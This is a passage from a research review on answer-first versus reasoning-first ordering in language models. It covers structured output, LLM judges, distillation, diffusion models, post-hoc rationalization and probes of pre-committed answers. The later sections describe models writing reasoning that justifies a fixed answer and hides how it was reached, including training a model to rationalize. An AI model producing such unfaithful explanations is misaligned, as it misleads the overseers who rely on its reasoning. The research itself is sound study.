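The largest drop in accuracy in Fan's study came from forced function calling, in which the model must reply by filling in a function's inputs. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hardest MATH problems in free text and 10% in this mode. It wrote no reasoning outside the function's inputs, and its typical reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When Fan let the model choose whether to call the function, it did so 8% of the time and scored 57%. Lee and colleagues relate such restrictions to a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model limited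 to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, cannot solve problems outside the complexity class TC⁰.

These results suggest that developers who need structured output would do better to let the model reason in free text before it fills in any fields. But none of the experiments changed only the order of the fields within a single format.

### Putting the label before the evidence

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested both orders. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro documents to classify, using 300 items from each of five datasets. They asked for JSON containing a label and the passages that supported it, with the label first in one condition and the passages first in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

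| Dataset | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (treatment effects) | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

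GPT-4 scored about four to five points higher on four datasets when it gave the label first. Elbakian and Carton report significant differences on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. None of Gemini's differences was statistically significant.

The exception, Evidence Inference, is hard to interpret. When GPT-4 had to give its evidence first on this dataset, 40% of its replies contained no passage that appeared in the document. The paper's counts show that GPT-4's score of 88.8% covers only the other 179 items, which may have been easier.

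Unlike working through a problem, quoting a passage gives the model no new intermediate result, because the passage is already in the context. Quoting may still draw the model's attention to the right place, but a badly chosen passage can mislead it. On SciFact, GPT-4's quotations overlapped closely with the passages human annotators chose when its label was right, and hardly at all when its label was wrong. This doesn't prove that the quotations caused the errors, because a model that misunderstands a document is likely to get both the passage and the label wrong.

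Answering first had a larger advantage in a test with images. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL a picture and three statements about it, exactly one of them true. The false statements were culturally plausible, so the model had to look at the picture to rule them out. Asking for the answer before the explanation reduced the larger model's error rate from 9.2% to 5.0% and the smaller model's from 14.2% to 8.2%, which was lower than the larger model's rate when it reasoned first.

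Changing the order altered 39 of the larger model's 500 answers. It corrected 29 errors, introduced 8 and replaced one wrong answer with another in 2 cases. If the new order had only made the answers more random, it would have caused more new errors and more switches between wrong answers.

Hoque and Hossain had expected this result. They thought that fluently describing a false statement could strengthen the model's assumptions about what such a scene usually contains. The written reasoning would then start a snowball of errors, which answering first would avoid. They did not examine the explanations to check whether this happened.

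### Automated judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two replies to a request is better. They commonly test a judge by swapping the order of the replies and asking again. A judge that chooses by quality will pick the same reply both times, but one with a position bias may pick whichever reply comes first, so its verdict changes after the swap.

A program can get a judge model's verdict by letting the model write a reply and finding the verdict in the text, or by comparing the probabilities of the two verdict letters at the first token and choosing the more likely letter. The second method takes little compute and always returns a verdict, even if the model would have begun its reply with something else.

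In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared the two methods on five small open models, with any separate reasoning mode switched off. They told the models, which were acting as judges, to answer with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models still began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark with technical questions that invite step-by-step work. On LLMBar, which has shorter comparisons, Qwen3-8B always began with a verdict.

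The researchers collected 924 pairs of replies on which a judge did not begin with a verdict in both presentations. When they took the verdict from the first token anyway, swapping the replies flipped it on 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. In 827 of the 829 first-token flips, the judge chose the first reply both times, so its preference before writing anything depended almost entirely on position.

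Overall accuracy barely moved. The two methods differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. This is possible because of how flips affect the score. On a pair where the verdict flips, the judge is right in exactly one of the two presentations. If F is the share of pairs that flip and q is the judge's accuracy on the rest, its accuracy over both presentations is

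F/2 + (1 − F)q.

When q is one half, the result is one half for any F. The Qwen3 judges were close to chance on the 924 pairs with either method. Writing first made their verdicts depend less on position but did not make them much better at finding the stronger reply, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown the difference.

Villuri and colleagues also checked how often a judge that began with a verdict ended with the opposite one. Qwen3-4B did so in 5.5% of the replies they could read, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none. These low rates do not show that stating a verdict first makes a judge stick to it. The prompt asked for a single character, so many replies may have contained no reasoning that could have led to a change, and some of the opening verdicts were right.

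Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort made it modestly more consistent. Asking judges to write down their criteria once per question, and then apply them to every pair of answers, reduced inconsistency after swapping the answers by 16.1%. These tests varied how much the judges reasoned and what they wrote beforehand, so they cannot separate the effect of reasoning before answering from the effect of extra work.

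### Training on explanations that follow the answer

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student usually learns more when the training text includes the teacher's explanations as well as its answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested whether the explanation should come before or after the answer.

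Researchers trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, with explanations written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the model was more accurate when trained with the explanation after the answer than before it. The advantage ranged from 0.6 to 9 percentage points. GPT-2, for example, scored 63.1% on one set after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the explanation first and 70.9% with the answer first.

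At first sight this contradicts the result from Wei and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from reasoning after the answer. But Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, while Wadhwa and colleagues changed the model. Training on an answer a followed by an explanation r adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to reduce

−log p(a | x; θ) − log p(r | x, a; θ).

Both terms depend on the same weights, so learning to predict the explanation can change how the model represents the question, and therefore the probability of the right answer, p(a | x; θ). After training, the student does not have to write the explanation, because its weights are fixed and text that comes after the answer cannot influence the answer.

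Shuffling the words of the explanations hurt GPT-2 much more when the explanation came before the answer. When it came after, the students lost little accuracy, with GPT-2 going from 70.9% to 69.6%. They still benefited from the words, although the text no longer made an argument. When it came before, GPT-2 fell from 67.2% to 34.6%. In that condition, the student had learned to write scrambled text and had to base its answer on it.

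The explanation-first condition may also be a poor example of reasoning before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer and asked for an explanation, and the sample explanation in their paper opens with "The answer is B". A student that imitates such an explanation states its answer at the start and repeats it at the end. In part of the comparison, both conditions may therefore put the answer before the reasoning.

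The experiment gives developers a reason to put explanations after answers when they train small models on questions like these. It does not show that a model that has already been trained answers more accurately when it states its answer before reasoning.

### Does the effect grow with the number of steps?

Reasoning first greatly improved accuracy on coin flips, but it had no effect or lowered accuracy when models quoted evidence or checked statements about a picture. The benefit may grow with the number of sequential steps a question requires. Wei and colleagues divided the MAWPS word problems into four groups, which allows a fairly direct test because three groups need only one or two steps and the fourth, MultiArith, needs several. Each cell shows the percentage correct without written reasoning and then with reasoning first.

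| Group | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one step) | 73.2 → 76.2 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| SingleEq | 48.8 → 58.7 | 82.7 → 86.6 | 86.5 → 92.3 |
| AddSub | 43.0 → 51.9 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 7.6 → 44.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 42.2 → 94.7 |

The gains on MultiArith were between 37 and 58 points, while no other gain exceeded 10. For GPT-3 and PaLM, this is partly because they already solved most of the easier problems. But LaMDA started below 50% on SingleEq and AddSub and still gained only about nine or ten points. The table compares reasoning with no reasoning, but the two answer-first conditions gave nearly the same score on MAWPS as a whole, so the effect of order is probably similar.

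The hypothesis holds less well across different kinds of tasks. Joining the last letters of two words takes little serial work, because the two lookups are independent and only their results need to be combined. Yet reasoning first raised LaMDA's accuracy by 77.5 points over answering first, more than on any other task. The likely reason is that a model receives a common word as a single token, not as separate letters. It may be able to recall one letter when it writes about one word at a time, but not two letters at once before it has written anything.

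GSM8K problems, by contrast, need several steps, but LaMDA gained only about 8 points on them from reasoning first. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found serious errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of them. PaLM 540B was better at writing correct steps, and its accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of a LaMDA model with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

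The benefit therefore depends on what the model can do with written steps that it cannot do without them, and on how often those steps are wrong. If reasoning first corrects R answers out of n and spoils S, the accuracy changes by

(R − S)/n.

Reasoning first tends to correct more answers as the amount of serial work increases, provided the model can carry out each step. For multi-step arithmetic with a capable model, it corrects far more answers than it spoils. It can spoil many answers when the model could have answered correctly at once and the written text gives it something false to rely on. In Hoque and Hossain's test with the larger model, moving from answer first to reasoning first would have corrected 8 answers and spoiled 29.

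This claim is weaker than the claim that the effect of order is proportional to the amount of serial work. It is also harder to test, because R depends on the model as well as the problem. A good experiment would vary only the number of dependent steps, measure how well the model performs each step alone, and run the same request both answer first and reasoning first. The coin task would suit this because people can be added without making any single flip harder.

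### Truncated replies, length and hidden reasoning

A limit on reply length can make reasoning first look worse than it is. The answer comes at the end, so a reply cut off before that point gets no credit, while an answer-first reply can lose most of its explanation and still count as correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced an implausibly low score of 27.2% for a Qwen model to reasoning that had been cut short.

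Truncated replies explain much of the disagreement between two findings on Claude Haiku 4.5. Fan found that the model's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON form, largely because replies ran into the token limit. Lee and colleagues used a form with only two fields and found no loss of accuracy. Truncation does not explain all of Fan's results, since GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when the token limit was four times as high and it finished every reply.

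Hoque and Hossain also checked for truncation, but only in another model, InternVL2, for which they had saved the full replies. When InternVL2 had to reason first, it stopped before giving its answer in 16 of 500 cases. Excluding the unreadable replies lowered its error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%.

Asking for a certain format or order can also make the model write less. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question, typically by 162 tokens. Answers that had been correct in free text were most likely to become wrong when the reply became much longer or much shorter. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from shorter reasoning, even when the answer comes last. InterviewMate's word limit may have affected the car wash results in the same way.

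Hidden reasoning can make the order of answer and reasoning seem not to matter, because the model has worked through the problem before it fills in the first field. Lee and colleagues found that with hidden reasoning off, asking for a fixed format lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 8 points on mathematics and 11 on logic puzzles. With hidden reasoning on, the model did slightly better with the format than without it.

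An experiment that finds no order effect is therefore informative only if the model did no hidden reasoning before answering. Elbakian and Carton's results meet this condition because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no separate reasoning phase. On their tasks, the models answered first and lost little or no accuracy.

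## Models that do not generate from left to right

The models discussed so far fix words in the order they appear on the page. When these models put an answer before the reasoning, they also fix it first, so experiments with them cannot show whether the harm comes from the answer's position or from when it is fixed. Diffusion language models can fill in a reply in almost any order, so they may fix the answer last even when it appears at the top of the reply, or early even when it appears at the end.

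### How masked diffusion works

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model learned to restore masked tokens in each text, with the share masked varying randomly from almost none to almost all. LLaDA is a transformer, but its attention runs in both directions, so it can use the text on both sides of a token to predict it.

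It writes a reply as follows:

1. The program puts a fixed number of blank positions after the prompt, for example 256. Researchers call these positions the canvas.
2. The model predicts a token for every blank position in a single forward pass.
3. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probability and makes the other positions blank again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no blanks are left.

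Suppose half of the positions are blank and only a quarter should be blank after the next step. The program then keeps half of the new predictions. If there are as many steps as positions, it keeps one token per step.

In this standard procedure, the program never changes or removes a token it has kept. It discards the other predictions at each step, so only the kept tokens carry over to the next. An answer left blank for 200 steps can therefore draw on everything the model has filled in by then, even if the answer is at the top of the page.

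Some newer models can revise tokens they have already written. Google's DiffusionGemma refines text in blocks of 256 tokens (Thakoor, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), it starts from random tokens instead of blanks, and no token is final until the whole block is. But a model that can revise its text may make little use of that ability. In *Sumi* (2026), another model of this kind had extra steps in which to overwrite its own tokens, but at most one answer in 30 changed, and accuracy stayed the same.

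### Asking a diffusion model for the answer first

*Thinking Out of Order* compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, on a new benchmark called ReasonOrderQA. Each of its 1,000 problems has three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, and the model has to find them and put them into a formula. The researchers prompted the models to give either the reasoning or the answer first, and also changed the order in which LLaDA filled in its reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

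| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26% |

LLaDA was much less sensitive to the requested order, but Qwen was still better when it could reason first. (The paper gives LLaDA's largest loss as 17% here but as 4% or 14% elsewhere.)

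The study also tested Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model. On GSM8K, asking for the answer first reduced Qwen's accuracy by about 67% and Dream's by about 46%, but LLaDA's by only a few percent. Dream may have kept some left-to-right behavior from its earlier training.

LLaDA seems to do better because it is less confident about hard answers, so the program leaves them blank for longer. On average, the answer to X + Y + Z was complete after 10 of the 256 steps, compared with 13 for X + Y − Z, 63 for (X + Y) × Z and 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. When the program forced LLaDA to fill from left to right, the answers to all four formulas were complete within 10 to 13 steps.

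When the answer was printed first, LLaDA scored 57.3% if it filled the most confident positions first and 47.2% if it filled from left to right. The model, the questions and the printed order were the same, so this comparison is more informative than the one with Qwen. But forcing LLaDA to go from left to right also lowered its score by 5 points when it reasoned first, so only about half of the 10-point difference is specific to answering first.

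### When waiting does not help

A late answer can still be wrong. On the hardest formula, LLaDA finished its answers latest and got only 1 of 109 problems right. On (X + Y) × Z, it completed its correct answers at about step 30 on average, compared with step 63 for all its answers to that formula. Low confidence delays an answer whether the model is still computing it or will never manage to.

*Thinking Out of Order* identifies two conditions under which the protection weakens. The first is when the answer appears about as easy for the model to predict as the steps leading to it. On X + Y − Z, LLaDA completed its answer early, and its accuracy stayed at around 55% from step 20 onward. The second is when the canvas is long. With 64 positions, the model's predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps, but with 256 positions this took 20 to 87 steps.

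On the longer canvas, LLaDA completed the answer to X + Y − Z by step 13, but its list of hidden numbers was not reliable until step 49. This order does not by itself show premature commitment, because an early answer is premature only if the model has not yet computed it. For X + Y + Z the gap was even wider, with the answer complete by step 10 and the list reliable only at step 87, yet LLaDA got more than 95% of those problems right. It could evidently add three small numbers without writing them down first.

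### Early answers at the end of the page

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied replies in which the reasoning appears above the answer. They call a token committed once it is visible and the program will never blank it again. Here, an answer is early if the model committed it before the median token of the reasoning.

The researchers compared free order with a rule that let the model fill only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank. This rule keeps the model close to left-to-right order, so it has to write the reasoning before the answer. They tested LLaDA on 1,069 GSM8K questions with two prompts. One specified only how the reply should end, and the other also included "Let's think step by step".

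| Prompt | Accuracy, free order | Accuracy, restricted order | Early answers in free order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending only | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

In free order, telling LLaDA to think step by step made early answers more common and slightly lowered accuracy. The model usually wrote out its reasoning anyway, so the instruction added little. With the first prompt, the restricted order corrected 59.5% of the errors that had come with an early answer, but only 16.4% of the other errors. This difference does not prove that early commitment caused the errors, because questions that lead to early answers may differ in other ways.

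Early answers were much more common on the competition problems of MATH-500. On a canvas of 512 positions, LLaDA typically committed its answer 23% of the way through the process and the median reasoning token halfway through. The answer was early in 74% of replies. The next table shows how much of the reasoning the models filled in after the answer in free order, and how many percentage points they gained from the restricted order. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA.

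| Canvas | LLaDA: after answer | Gain | LLaDA-1.5: after answer | Gain | Dream: after answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

The restricted order helped the LLaDA models most on the two shorter canvases, where they used most of the space for reasoning that could no longer affect the answer. Dream wrote almost nothing after its answer, and its gains followed no clear pattern. At 1,024 positions, 54 of its free-order replies filled the whole canvas, and all 54 were wrong. With such replies excluded, none of Dream's gains was statistically significant.

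When the researchers let LLaDA fill 1, 4, 16, 64 or 128 positions from the leftmost blank, the timing of the answer changed, but accuracy did not clearly change with it. The results therefore do not support a general rule that later answers are more accurate.

The two studies' findings on difficult questions can both be true, though they seem to disagree. *Thinking Out of Order* found that LLaDA commits hard answers later, while Yeom and colleagues found that early answers rose from 36% to 92% of replies across the difficulty levels of MATH. In *Thinking Out of Order*, answers to the easier MATH problems were complete at about step 49 of 256, and answers to the harder ones between steps 68 and 73, which still left more than 70% of the steps to go.

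### Holding back the answer

To test whether early commitment causes errors, Yeom and colleagues gave 640 GSM8K questions four answer options each. The canvas contained 280 blank positions for reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and one blank position for the letter. In one condition, the program kept the answer position blank until step 140, about halfway through.

Any interference with the order might change accuracy, so the researchers added a control. For each question, they found a reasoning token that the model normally committed at almost the same time as the answer, and held that token back until step 140 instead.

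| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Difference between the delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying the reasoning token. In Dream, it changed 18.0% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. The printed order never changed, and the delay gave the model no information about the correct option, so the improvement must come from fixing the answer later.

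Yeom and colleagues limit this causal claim to replies with a reserved place for the answer. Reserving a place seems to make the models settle on an answer earlier. LLaDA committed the answer letter 2% of the way through and Dream less than 1%, compared with 23% and 42% when they wrote freely on MATH. The tasks also differed, so the reserved place may not explain the whole difference. The control also has a weakness. An answer may affect the rest of the text more than an ordinary reasoning token does, so delaying some other influential token might have helped as much.

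*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift on GSM8K when "Answer:" was added to mark where LLaDA's answer would go. Among questions that LLaDA eventually got right, the share on which the correct answer had appeared as the model's top prediction within the first quarter of the steps rose from 8% to 60%. Because these figures leave out the questions LLaDA got wrong, they do not show how often early predictions are wrong.

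### Printing early and fixing early

Together, the two studies suggest that the harm comes from fixing the answer early, not from placing it early in the text. LLaDA lost fairly little accuracy when it put its answer at the top, because it often filled the answer in later. When it put the answer at the bottom but fixed it early, it made errors that a delay could correct.

When LLaDA fills positions in random order, the answer becomes fixed about halfway through on average, wherever it appears in the text. Yet accuracy under random filling fell from 60.1% to 51.1% when the prompt asked for the answer first. The timing of the answer cannot easily explain this loss, so the printed order or the wording of the prompt probably lowers accuracy too. LLaDA may have been trained on fewer texts in which the answer comes first.

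A diffusion model can also be committed to an answer while the answer is still blank. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) withheld the facts needed for a multiple-choice question until three diffusion models had filled in much of their replies. Liao and Li then blanked out either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and let the models fill the gaps. Average accuracy was 55.6% when the old reasoning stayed and 96.7% when it was removed. On questions without answer options, the difference was 46 percentage points for LLaDA and 63 for its successor iLLaDA, but only 1 for Dream. The old reasoning often led the LLaDA models back to their old answer.

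Free order can also affect the reasoning. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that diffusion models tend to skip uncertain connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Since" and fill them in later, when the text on both sides has already determined what they must connect. In single attempts, free order was competitive with left-to-right order and often better. But when LLaDA had 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming set, it solved 21.3% of them only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

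### How far this applies to left-to-right models

A left-to-right model cannot write its answer first and revise it later. Its developers can still put the answer first for the reader by having the model reason before answering, visibly or in a hidden phase, and using a program to move the finished answer to the top. If accuracy depends on when the model commits to an answer and not on where the answer appears, this should not reduce accuracy.

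Premature commitment should, if anything, be a bigger problem in these models. When LLaDA commits to an answer at step 10, it has already filled in tokens during nine earlier passes, whereas a left-to-right model that has to begin with its answer has only the prompt to work from.

The effects may differ in size in other models, however. All the models in the two studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that LLaDA still performed worse than strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5. LLaDA and Qwen also differ in their training, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to the order of generation alone. A diffusion model also has an empty place for the answer in its input while it generates the reasoning, which a left-to-right model does not.

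DiffusionGemma would allow a closer comparison. Google made it from a left-to-right model, Gemma 4, and according to Thakoor it can still generate from left to right with only a small loss of quality. Researchers could run the same weights in both modes with prompts that require the answer first, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

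## Whether a fixed answer causes the explanation that follows

Holding back LLaDA's answer made it more accurate, so fixing an answer too early can make it wrong. Premises 4 and 5 also make a claim about the explanation, that GPT-4 wrote "3 × 3577" because "No" was already in its reply and would not have written it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. They found that models reject many of their own false claims in a new session, but we can't infer from this what the models would have written after a different answer.

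### What counts as post-hoc rationalization

Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established. Reasoning that appears before the answer in the text can still be post-hoc, because it may have had no effect on the answer.

An explanation that follows the answer can also accurately reflect how the model reached it. A model asked whether 10731 is prime might reply "No, it is 3 × 3577". The factorization is correct and proves the answer, and the model may have relied on the factor 3 when it produced "No". Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful in this sense.

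Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it has already fixed, and that does not reflect how it reached that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes it from reasoning with gaps or contradictions between the steps. A rationalization may consist entirely of true statements, but in snowballing it includes false ones that the model would otherwise reject.

Written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B, and the model works through the problem and arrives at B without mentioning the hint. If the hint influenced the answer, the explanation is incomplete, but the written steps may still have contributed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

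A settled answer and a misleading explanation do not always occur together. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the initial belief was weak.

### Three accounts of a false explanation

GPT-4's false factorization could have come about in at least three ways:

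- **Consistency.** The word "No" is in the context, and the model writes text that agrees with it.
- **Shared bias.** Something in the model's processing of the question, such as an association between large numbers and factorizations, produces both the "No" and the factors. The verdict itself has no influence.
- **Training.** The model has learned from its training examples to give an answer and then justify it, whatever the answer is.

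One way to test whether the answer causes the explanation is to take a prime number that the model correctly calls prime, replace its "Yes" with "No", and let it continue. In a left-to-right model, the replacement doesn't change how the model processed the question or any bias that arose during that processing.

| Account | What the model should write after the inserted "No" |
|---|---|
| Consistency | A false factorization |
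| Shared bias | Reasons why the number is prime, or a retraction |
| Training | A false factorization if its training examples justified their answers, and more retractions if they included corrections |

Let s(v) be the share of explanations that support "No" after the inserted verdict v. The effect of the verdict is then

s(No) − s(Yes).

The verdict's effect on the explanation is 1 if the explanation always matches the verdict and 0 if the verdict makes no difference. A value in between would mean that the verdict and something else both matter. The test cannot separate consistency from training in a single model, because on the training account, training produces the habit of consistency. Separating them would require models with different training.

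*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such tests are limited because explaining a forced answer is not the same as explaining a chosen one. Random sampling can avoid this problem. If a model gives both "Yes" and "No" a fair probability, researchers can run the same question many times and compare the explanations that follow each word. The runs are identical up to that word, so chance determines which answer appears, and the model produces both answers itself.

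### Experiments that insert or change an early statement

Nobody seems to have run this test on questions like those Zhang and colleagues used. The closest experiments insert some other statement, or measure the model's later answer instead of its explanation.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to secretly choose one of ten numbered options in a guessing game and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own, and the models' later reports were spread over the ten options. When Shkolnikov let random sampling pick an option and added it to the conversation, the models kept to it in about 99% of cases. Their explanations also followed this randomly chosen option.

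This is good evidence that a stated choice can cause a later explanation. But no option in the game was right or wrong, so the randomly chosen one could not conflict with anything the models knew. When the question is about a prime number, the model's knowledge may conflict with the inserted verdict.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested statements that conflicted with what the model would otherwise answer. Qwen3.5-27B had to reason for two to four sentences and then choose one of four options. On questions it almost never missed, a note stating only that a wrong option was the answer raised its error rate from about 1% to 10.9% or 21.7%, depending on where the note appeared. Adding a persuasive false argument to the note raised the rate to as much as 67.2%. A bare answer in the context therefore usually failed to change the model's conclusion. However, the note came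 from someone else, whereas a verdict token is part of the model's own reply.

It is unclear how much it matters whether the earlier answer is the model's own. Ni also showed the model its earlier answer together with the reasoning for it. When that answer was wrong, a note giving the correct option fixed only 23% of the errors, compared with 80% when the earlier answer was absent. When the earlier answer was correct, it protected the model from wrong advice, whether Ni presented it as the model's own or as another participant's. By contrast, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model favored an earlier answer when it was its own, but not when it was told that the answer came from another model. Ni included the full reasoning, which may keep a model from changing an answer regardless of who wrote it.

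In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers with factual errors from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each, and let the model continue. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the first error affected what followed. But inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. These results support premise 4 but not premise 5, because the models mostly lacked the knowledge that an early mistake is supposed to suppress. However, the questions were about obscure facts, and the models in the 2023 experiments often rejected their own claims.

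*Reliability Scales Inversely* also intervened after a model's first false claim, by changing how the model picked its next words. This removed 35% to 74% of later unsupported claims in six models. The method used a second, stronger model to judge the candidate words, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports the training account. It compared how often models corrected errors in their own output with how often they corrected errors in text from outside. The shortfall for their own output averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this shortfall by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the context. Models trained on few corrections rarely began one themselves. The consistency account could also explain the effect of "Wait", since the word is part of the context and a correction naturally follows it. On either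 account, a wrong statement does not force the model to defend it.

Training can teach a model to rationalize a fixed answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers put the correct answer into each prompt and trained a model to write plausible reasoning for it. They trained an ordinary model on the same reasoning text for comparison. Only the prompts differed, so a reader could not have told from the training reasoning alone which model was learning to rationalize.

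Models sometimes fail to construct a coherent explanation for an answer they are given. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and asked for the reasoning of a student who might have reached it. In one case, the model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the given answer, 36. The given answer affected the last step but did not keep the model from solving the problem first.

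### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Rationalization does not require a visible verdict. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied replies in which the reasoning came first and looked for a pre-committed answer, i.e., one already fixed in the model's internal state. They tested two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers:

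- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima;
- whether a conclusion follows from a short list of premises;
- whether an action is socially acceptable;
- whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before the model had written anything, the researchers recorded the vector in each layer. They averaged the vectors from training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

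w = μ_yes − μ_no.

This difference served as a probe. The more closely the vector for a new question aligned with w, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes". The table gives the probe's AUC, which is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
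|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probe seems to track the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, which it could not have done by detecting only the correct answers.

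Cox and colleagues attribute the lower scores on logical deduction to the models working out those answers while they write. Reasoning helped most on this task overall, which fits their explanation, but the differences between models fit it less well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning here, from 65.4% to 89.6%, but its answers were also the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict.

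To check whether the models needed their written reasoning, the researchers replaced it with "..." in 50 correct replies for each model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They also replaced the reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, where the probe was nearly perfect, this changed 52% to 78% of the answers. So a model can have an answer before it writes anything and still change it when the written reasoning implies the opposite.

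### Steering the model toward the wrong answer

A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal state while it wrote. At every position after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to the vector x in the layer where the probe worked best:

x′ = x + αw.

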